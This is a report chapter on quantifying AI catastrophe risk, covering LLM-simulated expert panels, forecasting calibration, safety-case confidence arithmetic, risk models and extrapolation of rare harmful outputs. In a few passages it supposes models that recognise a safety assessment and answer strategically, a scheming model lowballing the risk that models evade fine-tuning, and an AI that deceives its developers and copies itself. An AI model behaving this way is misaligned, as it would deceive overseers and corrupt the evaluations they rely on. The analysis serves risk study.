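Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to assess eight defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken or overturn a step in a safety case, in this instance a case for the claim that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of the doubts a 62% to 73% chance of being justified and the eighth a 19% chance. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but repeated runs wouldn't reveal a consistent bias in the estimates.

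### A model in place of cyber experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, asked a language model narrower questions. For each step of a cyberattack, such as writing the malware, they asked how likely attackers were to succeed with help from an AI system of a given ability. They specified that ability by naming the hardest benchmark task the system could reliably solve.

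Their prompts had two stages. In the first, the model analyzed the benchmark task, the skills it required and what else a system with those skills could do. In the second, it estimated the lowest and highest plausible success rates, then checked whether its estimate was overconfident, underconfident or unrealistic. Murray and colleagues collected one answer for each of five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists and took the arithmetic mean.

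The researchers checked the model's estimates in four ways. From descriptions alone, the model identified which tasks had taken human contestants longer. Its probabilities rose as the benchmark tasks got harder, and they moved in sensible directions when the researchers changed the attackers' skill or the defenders' precautions. Its answers also followed a pattern similar to that of one of two groups of human experts. These checks are good evidence that the model can rank situations, but none of them tested its probabilities against how often real attacks succeed.

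The ransomware study gives a closer comparison with people. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the expected damage would be 37 times lower. In some of the study's totals, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the risk was more than ten times the model's.

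The model was also less coherent than the people. It sometimes estimated a lower chance of success for attackers whose AI system could solve a harder task, even though it was told in the prompt that this system could also solve all the easier tasks. The researchers suggest that the model may have been reacting to how relevant each task looked, or may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than they did when they ranked them.

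### Agreement with experts and accuracy

A model's answers can match those of human experts and still be wrong, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparisons. A model learns from what experts have written, so its answers will probably reflect any assumption common in their writing. The designers of Castle Bravo ignored lithium-7, and a model trained on the physics reports of 1953 might well have left it out too.

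The experts may also disagree with each other. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave simulated panels the questions from an earlier study of AI and malware, in which two human panels had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel run on GPT-5.1 was only 5 points from one of the human panels, so it was at least 11.6 points from the other. Comparing the model with only one human panel would therefore have made it look either very good or rather poor, depending on the panel.

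Models can also agree with each other but differ from people. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050, under strong warming, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each gave a median of about 65 millimeters, while the specialists' median was 120 millimeters.

The most useful part of Lorenz and Fritz's work used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, the two strongest models' predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual rates, and average errors of about five percentage points. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions became close to useless. The panels had done well largely because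 they knew which agents were strong, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AI catastrophes.

The simulated experts were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true success rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

### Why fifty copies aren't fifty judges

Averaging many judgments works well when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* judgments is then only as accurate as the average of

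*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, 50 simulated experts are worth about two independent judges, and so are 1,000.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the answers varied, but not how correlated the errors were. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels received feedback and revised their answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A narrow final range is therefore mostly a result of the procedure. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models.

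Using several models helps, but only if they are good enough. In a Metaculus forecasting tournament in summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots almost matched a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

### Forecasting accuracy in 2026

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found superforecasters still modestly ahead on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that uses questions from prediction markets and public databases. By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

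The summer tournament supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

There are two objections to the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024, so newer AI systems are being compared with an old human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest here, but the point is fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the market questions, where forecasters are given the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters on the August leaderboard, including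 the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price, so a system can score well on these questions by staying close to it.

An AI catastrophe has no market price worth copying and no database of past cases. A language model that is excellent at using such sources could therefore still be poor at estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Calibration is a problem even on ordinary questions. *CHAIN* (2026), a paper on correcting language models' forecasts, describes the models' overconfidence as persistent and widespread, and says it varies with subject and question type. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve this. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate tool to turn a model's single probability into a range, and the width of the range predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence did.

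Models can also distort a probability when they put it into words, which is how many readers will receive it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 described likelihoods very accurately, with a calibration score of 0.96, but that most other models did not. No model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain an estimate was.

### Stated probabilities below 1%

No published test appears to check whether language models are calibrated at probabilities far below 1%, such as one in a million, and the existing tests couldn't detect miscalibration there. Lorenz and Fritz, for example, measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal bands, so predictions of one in a million and 9% fell in the same band. Two of their benchmarks had 40 tasks each, so the lowest possible success rate above zero was 2.5%. The third had 1,507 tasks, which lowered that minimum to about 0.07%,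 still about 660 times one in a million.

Corrections that improve ordinary forecasts can change very small probabilities by a large factor. A common correction multiplies the log odds by a constant that analysts choose using past questions. With a constant of 1.2, a forecast of 30% becomes 27%, and one in a million becomes 1 in 16 million. With a constant of 0.8, 30% becomes 34%, and one in a million becomes 1 in 63,000. A few hundred ordinary questions might not be enough to tell which constant is better, and even if they were, nobody would know whether that constant still applied to probabilities as small as one in a million.

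It is also unclear how much a model's tiny probabilities depend on the wording of the question. The closest evidence is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tested 38 prompts with four older models on 100 questions. Asking the model to act as a superforecaster, think in frequencies, or beware of round numbers made no significant difference to accuracy, nor did warning it about overconfidence. Such a warning hadn't helped Gigerenzer's students either. Two prompts made the forecasts significantly worse, including one that told the model to use Bayesian reasoning.

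All 38 prompts asked for a percentage. Nobody seems to have tested whether models give different answers in odds, although the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute switched to odds and added examples. A researcher could easily test this by asking the same model for a percentage, for "1 in X" and for a power of ten, with and without examples. A gap of several orders of magnitude between the answers would show that the number came mostly from the format, though agreement wouldn't show that it was right.

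### Rounding and averaging near zero

Rounding alone can determine the result. Suppose a model answers only in whole percentages. For its answers to average one in a million, it would have to output 1% once in every 10,000 tries and 0% the rest of the time. With a panel of 50, the average will be either zero or at least 1 in 5,000.

If the model does give tiny probabilities, the result depends on how the researcher combines them. The table shows four panels of 100 answers.

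| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 10⁻⁶, one of 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 90 of 10⁻⁶, ten of 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 of 10⁻⁶, 60 of 1% | 6.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| 99 of 1%, one of zero | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 1% |

One high answer in a hundred can raise the arithmetic mean a hundredfold but barely changes the geometric mean. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other 99 answers are. Neither kind of outlier has much effect on the median unless it makes up most of the answers.

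How to combine the answers depends on why one differs so much from the rest. If each answer represents a separate view of the world, and each view is equally likely to be correct, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. If one simulated expert thought of a path to disaster that the other 99 missed, its answer of 1% should keep its influence on the average. But if the model misread the question, the researcher should discard that answer. No averaging rule can distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read the explanation that came with the 1% answer.

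The 50-expert panel's stopping rule would also work poorly for very small probabilities. The panel stopped once the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. If every answer were under 10%, the panel would stop after the first round, even if one expert said 5% and another said one in a billion, and the experts would never see each other's reasons.

If they did go on to further rounds, the weights would favor the lowest answers. If one expert moves from 1% to 3% and another from one in a million to three in a million, both triple their estimates, but the lower estimate moves 10,000 times less in percentage points, so it gets 10,000 times the weight. The weighted mean of their average answers is about four in a million, compared with 1% for a simple mean. Measuring the changes in logarithms would give the two experts equal weight.

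### Can a model judge the risk from models?

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call epistemic circularity. The model estimating the risk was trained in the same kind of way as the system under assessment, so the two may share flaws. The estimate can't include a way to misuse AI that the model is unable to identify. More capable models may also detect when they are taking part in a safety assessment and answer strategically.

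A low estimate is evidence of safety only if the estimator would have answered differently about a dangerous system. Suppose the estimator always gives a low estimate for a safe system, but also gives one for 90% of dangerous systems because of a shared blind spot. By Bayes' rule, a low estimate then multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.1.

Of the eight defeaters, GPT-4o-mini gave by far the lowest figure, 19%, to the possibility that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, the extra training that evaluators can use to bring out hidden abilities. Human experts might well have ranked it last too, and there is no reason to think that GPT-4o-mini was being strategic. But a scheming model would have a motive to give a low answer to exactly this question, and nobody could tell from the number alone whether the answer was strategic.

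One reply is that human panels are often impractical. Lorenz and Fritz note that a Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and that a major American study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. This is a good reason to use models for work that would otherwise not be done, but it doesn't make their estimates less biased.

Repeatability is a stronger argument, because researchers can rerun a simulated panel to find out where an estimate came from and fix any misunderstanding, which is much harder with a human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, both of their panels estimated that a successful attack would bring in a smaller ransom with AI than without it, which made little sense. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the amount paid is $550,000. The explanations showed that four of the five experts on each panel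 had multiplied the two numbers, although the question was only about the amount. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

But they suspected an error because the result was implausible and a human panel disagreed with it. They would have had no reason to investigate if the panel had made the same mistake, or if the quantity, like the probability of an AI catastrophe, had no obvious plausible range.

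Jackson and colleagues therefore favor panels that combine models with human oversight. They add that policymakers may trust human experts more even when models are equally accurate. In the ransomware study, a cybersecurity expert checked all the model's estimates of AI's effect for implausible ones. Developers could also use a rival's model to make the estimates. This would help with flaws specific to one company's training, though less with errors that all models learn from the same public text.

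Murray and colleagues hope to test their estimates by registering predictions before the results of uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. Comparing the two would show whether the estimator is accurate for individual steps of an attack, where success rates are high enough to measure.

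## Elicited numbers in AI safety cases and risk models

Analysts usually combine estimates from human experts or simulated panels before they reach whoever decides whether to release an AI model. They may do this in a safety case or in a risk model, which describes how harm could happen and how often. In both, how analysts combine the estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves.

### Where judgments enter a safety case

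In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues work through part of a hypothetical safety case. Its top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This depends on the claims that the system wouldn't help people carry out known kinds of cyberattack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Developers can't test a model on attacks that nobody has invented, so they support the second claim by arguing that they would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, and that such an attack wouldn't cause more than $1 billion of harm in that time.

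The seven-day claim depends on three other claims. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five days of that, and they must then take the system offline within one day. The evidence for the last claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure. The test supports the claim only if it resembled a real emergency, a condition that safety engineers call a side-claim. One defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, is that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

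Experts must judge how likely it is that staff would meet the one-day deadline, given the test result, and how likely it is that the test was realistic. Barrett and colleagues combine these judgments using Assurance 2.0, a framework described in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022). Assessors first check the logic and the evidence, then look for defeaters and try to answer them, and only then assign probabilities. If a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported, whatever their probabilities.

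A high probability for a claim doesn't show that the evidence for it is strong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an invented example in which a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. They assume a 98.5% probability that the program is correct before testing. A pass raises this to 99.5%, which only triples the odds. An interviewer should therefore ask experts for their probability before the evidence as well as after it.

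### Why seven elements need 99.3% each

The seven-day claim depends on seven elements: three judgments about evidence, a side-claim for each, and a further side-claim that the three activities follow each other without delay. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for combining them. Under the product rule, assessors multiply the probabilities, which is correct if the elements are independent:

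P(claim) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

Under the sum of doubts rule, they add up the doubts, where the doubt about an element is one minus its probability:

P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

This gives a lower bound that holds however the elements depend on each other.

Barrett and colleagues first tried made-up probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three judgments about evidence, and also assumed some doubt about the side-claims. The product rule gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the second rule gave a lower bound of zero on that confidence.

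Barrett and colleagues then asked how high the input probabilities would have to be for 95% confidence in the claim. If all seven elements have the same probability, the doubt in each can be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, so each needs about 99.3% confidence. The product rule gives almost the same answer. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more than seven elements.

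The same arithmetic shows what it would take to reduce the total doubt to one in a million.

| Total doubt allowed | Doubt per element, 7 elements | Doubt per element, 100 elements | Error-free judgments needed to check the 7-element figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.05% | 420 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 21,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 21 million |

The last column applies the rule of three to an assessor's record. For a total doubt of 10⁻⁶, the assessor could be wrong about only one in seven million elements. In the 1977 experiments, people who gave odds of a million to one were wrong about 7% of the time. If one of the seven elements has a probability of 99%, confidence in the whole claim can't exceed 99%, however strong the other six are.

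### Confidence in a claim and a probability inside it

A 10⁻⁶ probability that a safety claim is false is different from a 10⁻⁶ probability of catastrophe, because a false claim doesn't always lead to harm. For example, if a safety case claims that staff will shut the system down within seven days and they take eight, the claim is false, but there may have been no attack.

A claim can also contain a probability of its own. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that "the chance of an attack costing over $1 billion is at most one in a million per year". Barrett and colleagues compare the 95% to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times in 20, so it describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather.

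A decision-maker needs both the probability stated in a claim and the confidence that the claim is true, and can combine them with the formula from *Probing the Improbable*. If the yearly chance is one in a million when the claim is true and one in 1,000 when it is false, 95% confidence in the claim gives an overall yearly chance of about one in 20,000, which is about 50 times the claimed figure.

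Developers can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. For example, "The chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1% per year" is easier to support than "This system poses no cyber risk", and a regulator can compare the weaker claim with a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants to argue for a particular probability to put it in the claim and gather evidence for it directly, as engineers do for some nuclear systems. In aviation and car manufacturing, developers can also follow a standard that sets how much rigor each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard.

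### The same judgments can give very different totals

By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. Under both rules, every extra claim lowers the overall confidence, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a less detailed one. Assessors who use them also treat a group of claims as if all of them must hold, although some claims support each other.

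The new method starts with the question of how the claims are related. An example uses three claims with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims are related | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with no assumption about dependence | 55% | 45% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% | 39% |
| All are necessary, and each is more likely if the earlier ones hold | 76% | 24% |
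| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | 85% | 15% |
| Each covers the whole problem, and their coverage overlaps completely | 90% | 10% |
| Each covers the whole problem, and they fail independently | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The doubt in the first row is 150 times the doubt in the last. With higher probabilities the gap is much larger. If three claims each have a probability of 99% and all are necessary, the total doubt is about 3%. If they are instead independent arguments for the same conclusion, it is one in a million. An analyst can therefore arrive at an extreme probability that no expert gave, but only by assuming that the arguments share no flaws.

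Bloomfield and Rushby allow for shared flaws by multiplying the combined confidence by the assessor's confidence that the arguments are diverse. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are diverse, the combined confidence falls to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This correction seems too severe, because the test results would still count even if the analysis added nothing.

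They also re-examined the seven-day claim. Its three parts form a chain, because each deadline starts only after the previous step has succeeded. Multiplying their probabilities is therefore exactly right, so the low confidence in this example doesn't result from a crude rule.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers rank defeaters, partly by how much resolving each one would raise the total. Many engineers doubt that the numbers are useful at all. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other.

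### Counterexamples to confidence calculations

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 earlier methods. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples to look for implausible results, and found them for nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

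In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. Engineers have good evidence that they eliminated 20 of them, and they claim that the last has a probability below one in a million. Operating records then show that it happens far more often. The score for that claim drops from 0.82 to 0.33, but the system still passes because the method averages over the hazards, so the overall score only drops from 0.80 to 0.78.

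Results can also depend on how analysts group the hazards. In another version, there is strong evidence that one hazard has not been eliminated, and the system scores 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system, and reported that the score fell to 0.079. This looks like an arithmetic mistake, because the three remaining scores average 0.555, and dividing their sum by 21 instead of three gives 0.079. Grouping still matters after the correction, but the system would probably pass both times, not just before the merge as they claimed.

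A third counterexample concerns unlisted hazards. When Graydon and Holloway used one method and lowered the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

In a fourth, analysts describe how often failures happen and how severe they are as two separate distributions. Two systems can then look identical even if the common failures are trivial in one and catastrophic in the other. In Graydon and Holloway's example, the two systems' expected harm differs by a factor of about a million.

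Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids such results because assessors check the logic before they calculate anything. If records show that a hazard exceeds its limit, the claim about it is false, and the assessment stops until someone fixes the problem. This is a good answer for problems that assessors have noticed, but the only protection against a hazard that nobody has noticed is the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

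The reply also doesn't provide the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for. They wanted to know whether different assessors get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Only two of the 12 methods had been tested on people. One test used 31 students, and the other was a survey asking 21 safety experts whether they thought the method would work. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with derivations and invented examples.

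### Risk models that start from the harm

A safety case supports one claim. According to Touzet and colleagues, risk modelers try to list every path to harm and estimate how likely each one is, which people who write safety cases don't try to do. A developer can then use the risk modelers' results as evidence in a safety case.

Murray and colleagues build a risk model in six steps.

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
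2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system reached a given score.
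6. Run a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges many times, to get a distribution of total harm.

The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that the yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". Small changes at each step can greatly change the result. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each step's success rate to 60%, about 8% do.

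Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI in a different way, which Murray and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both summarize. Assessors search for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from the harms to the system. For the probability of each harmful scenario they use

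P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

They put severity and likelihood into broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and combine these into ten risk levels. Bands suit experts who can judge an order of magnitude but not an exact figure, but the uncertainty remains. If each of the three probabilities is known only to within a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000, which may be too wide a range to show whether a risk is below a limit.

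Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for deciding whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a set threshold. Each node stands for an uncertain fact, such as how skilled the attackers are or how good the defenses are. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Analysts supply the probability of each outcome for every combination of causes, and can update the whole network by Bayes' rule when new test results or incidents come in.

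The network's main advantage is that analysts can represent shared causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model is very good at hacking, and an attacker using it must complete three steps. The attacker succeeds at each step 90% of the time if the model is very good at hacking and 1% of the time if it isn't, so each step has an overall success rate of 9.9%. Multiplying the three rates gives about one in 1,000, but the true probability that all three steps succeed is 7.3%, or 75 times higher, because the same skill helps at every step.

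This advantage requires many more judgments. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### Does splitting the question help?

All of these methods assume that people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* by having 280 people estimate ten quantities with known answers. Splitting the question made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate otherwise. This result may not apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, even though that probability is also uncertain. The study did not test one-in-a-million probabilities, and people know much more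 about everyday quantities than about the steps toward an AI catastrophe.

Splitting can help because errors partly cancel. If someone estimates five factors and is typically wrong by a factor of three on each, in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. That is an improvement if a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 100, but not if it would be wrong by a factor of five. If all five errors go in the same direction, they compound. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent and that modelers can rarely justify this. Accounting for the dependence quickly becomes difficult, since five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten quantities form 45.

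The number of steps may also determine the answer. Ten steps with a probability of 25% each multiply to about one in a million, even though no expert gave an extreme probability, and a skeptic can lower the result further by adding an eleventh step. The experts may also forget that each answer should assume the earlier steps have happened. For example, if an AI system has deceived its developers and copied itself to other computers, its chance of acquiring money should be higher than it was at the start.

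Each extra claim that must hold in a safety case lowers confidence that the system is safe, while each extra step that must happen in a risk model lowers the probability of harm. Two analysts with the same beliefs could therefore reach very different conclusions about a system if one wrote a detailed safety case and the other a detailed attack scenario.

Splitting a question into parts also makes it easy to leave out whole paths, as people did with the incomplete fault trees. Someone who answers the question directly can make some allowance for paths they haven't thought of. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, direct forecasts were at least as well calibrated as those built from parts.

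The best argument for splitting an estimate into steps is that it shows where people disagree. Two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ may agree on every step except whether the attackers could obtain a particular material. They can then look for evidence on that step. An interviewer can also ask for a direct estimate before starting on the steps. If the direct estimate and the one calculated from the steps differ by a factor of 1,000, the expert should try to find out why before anyone uses either of them.

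### Bates on uncertainty about each step

Most people who estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps use a single best guess for each. Alex Bates argued in a 2022 essay, *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, that this is misleading, because uncertainty about each step makes low-risk worlds more common than the best guesses suggest.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of 50%. The total risk is 1.6%. Now suppose each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The average for each step is still 50%, and if the steps' probabilities are independent, the average total risk is still 1.6%. But the median total risk is only 0.07%. In 89% of the 64 possible combinations, at least two of the probabilities are low, which puts the total risk below 1%. About half of the average total risk comes from the one combination in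 which all six probabilities are 90%, where the risk is 53%.

This is useful for deciding what to research, because finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable. But it doesn't reduce the danger, so someone who has to decide now, without knowing which world is real, should still use the average of 1.6% to calculate the expected harm.

The result also depends on the steps being conjunctive, meaning that all of them must happen. If a catastrophe happens unless six precautions all work, the same mathematics makes high-risk worlds more common. The six steps must also be uncertain for different reasons. If one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, instead makes all six probabilities 10% or all six 90%, then half the worlds have a risk of one in a million and the other half have a risk of 53%. The average is 27%, about 17 times the figure from the best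 guesses. An expert who is sure that the world is of the first kind would honestly report one in a million, which doesn't reflect the risk in the other half.

### Lower bounds and validation

Jackson and colleagues based their list of open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. One possibility raised at the workshop was that many current risk models give only a lower bound on total risk, because modelers can cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. Even in cybersecurity, which has detailed lists of attack methods, models cover only part of the possible scenarios. Modelers studying loss of control over AI have no past cases to start from.

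A lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one. If the modeled scenarios add up to a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ and the limit is 10⁻⁵, the system fails. If they add up to 10⁻⁶, the regulator still doesn't know whether it passes. The lower bound itself holds only if the estimates for the modeled scenarios aren't too high.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Some participants worried that when data are scarce, a very detailed model gives a false sense of accuracy, because its results depend on many poorly supported assumptions. They preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence and aim for at least the right order of magnitude.

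The participants didn't agree on how to validate a model of events that have never happened. Flood modelers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but AI risk modelers have no record of catastrophes. They can check whether the result changes a lot when they vary an uncertain input, and whether the same inputs matter most when different experts answer, but a model can pass both checks and still be wrong. Modelers can also test parts of a model against uplift studies.

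Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but both imply that one precaution would reduce it more than another, which may be enough to choose between them. A shared result is weaker evidence if both models use the same experts or leave out the same scenarios.

They also suggest keeping a list of each model's assumptions and the evidence for them. Modelers could then update the estimates when an assumption fails instead of waiting for a yearly review. An assumption might fail, for example, when a developer releases a much more capable AI system.

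### How developers describe the remaining risk

AI developers usually use words rather than numbers to describe the risk that remains after their precautions. Murray and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for the risk it creates. A company might promise stronger security once a model can help someone make a biological weapon, without estimating how likely an attack would then be. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk did assess the remaining risk that its models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe, and called it very low but not negligible.

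Words like these don't imply more precision than the evidence supports, but readers can interpret them very differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. One reader might take "very low" to mean one in 100 and another one in a million, and neither could tell whether the risk was below a limit such as 10⁻⁴ per year.

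Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the damage doesn't change, people can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check. A developer who can't defend an exact figure could still give a range, such as "between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per year", define the event, and say which parts of the estimate came from measurements and which from judgment.

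## Measuring and extrapolating rare AI failures

Developers can measure some failure rates instead of asking anyone to judge them. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, has the new model write its own replies and checks them for bad behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, among behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) says the method cannot measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model answered a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

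Checking a lower rate by counting would take millions of graded replies, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it gets a harmful reply. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so they could calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to produce it. A test without failures can therefore still show how likely each query was to cause one.

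The method extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would expect the riskiest of 100,000 to produce the harmful sentence about one time in ten.

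On the right scale, this pattern is a straight line. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that for high scores

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores.

Extreme value theory gives the reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values approximately follows one of three types of distribution, much as the average of many values approximately follows a normal distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* becomes a straight line far enough into the tail. The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this type, or that a test of 1,000 queries reaches far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues argue informally for the Gumbel type, based on how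 a model's errors shrink during training, but their main evidence is that the forecasts often work.

One test of forecasts of rare AI failures used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the sampled queries' risk scores.

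The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually gets the order of magnitude roughly right, but its misses can be very large.

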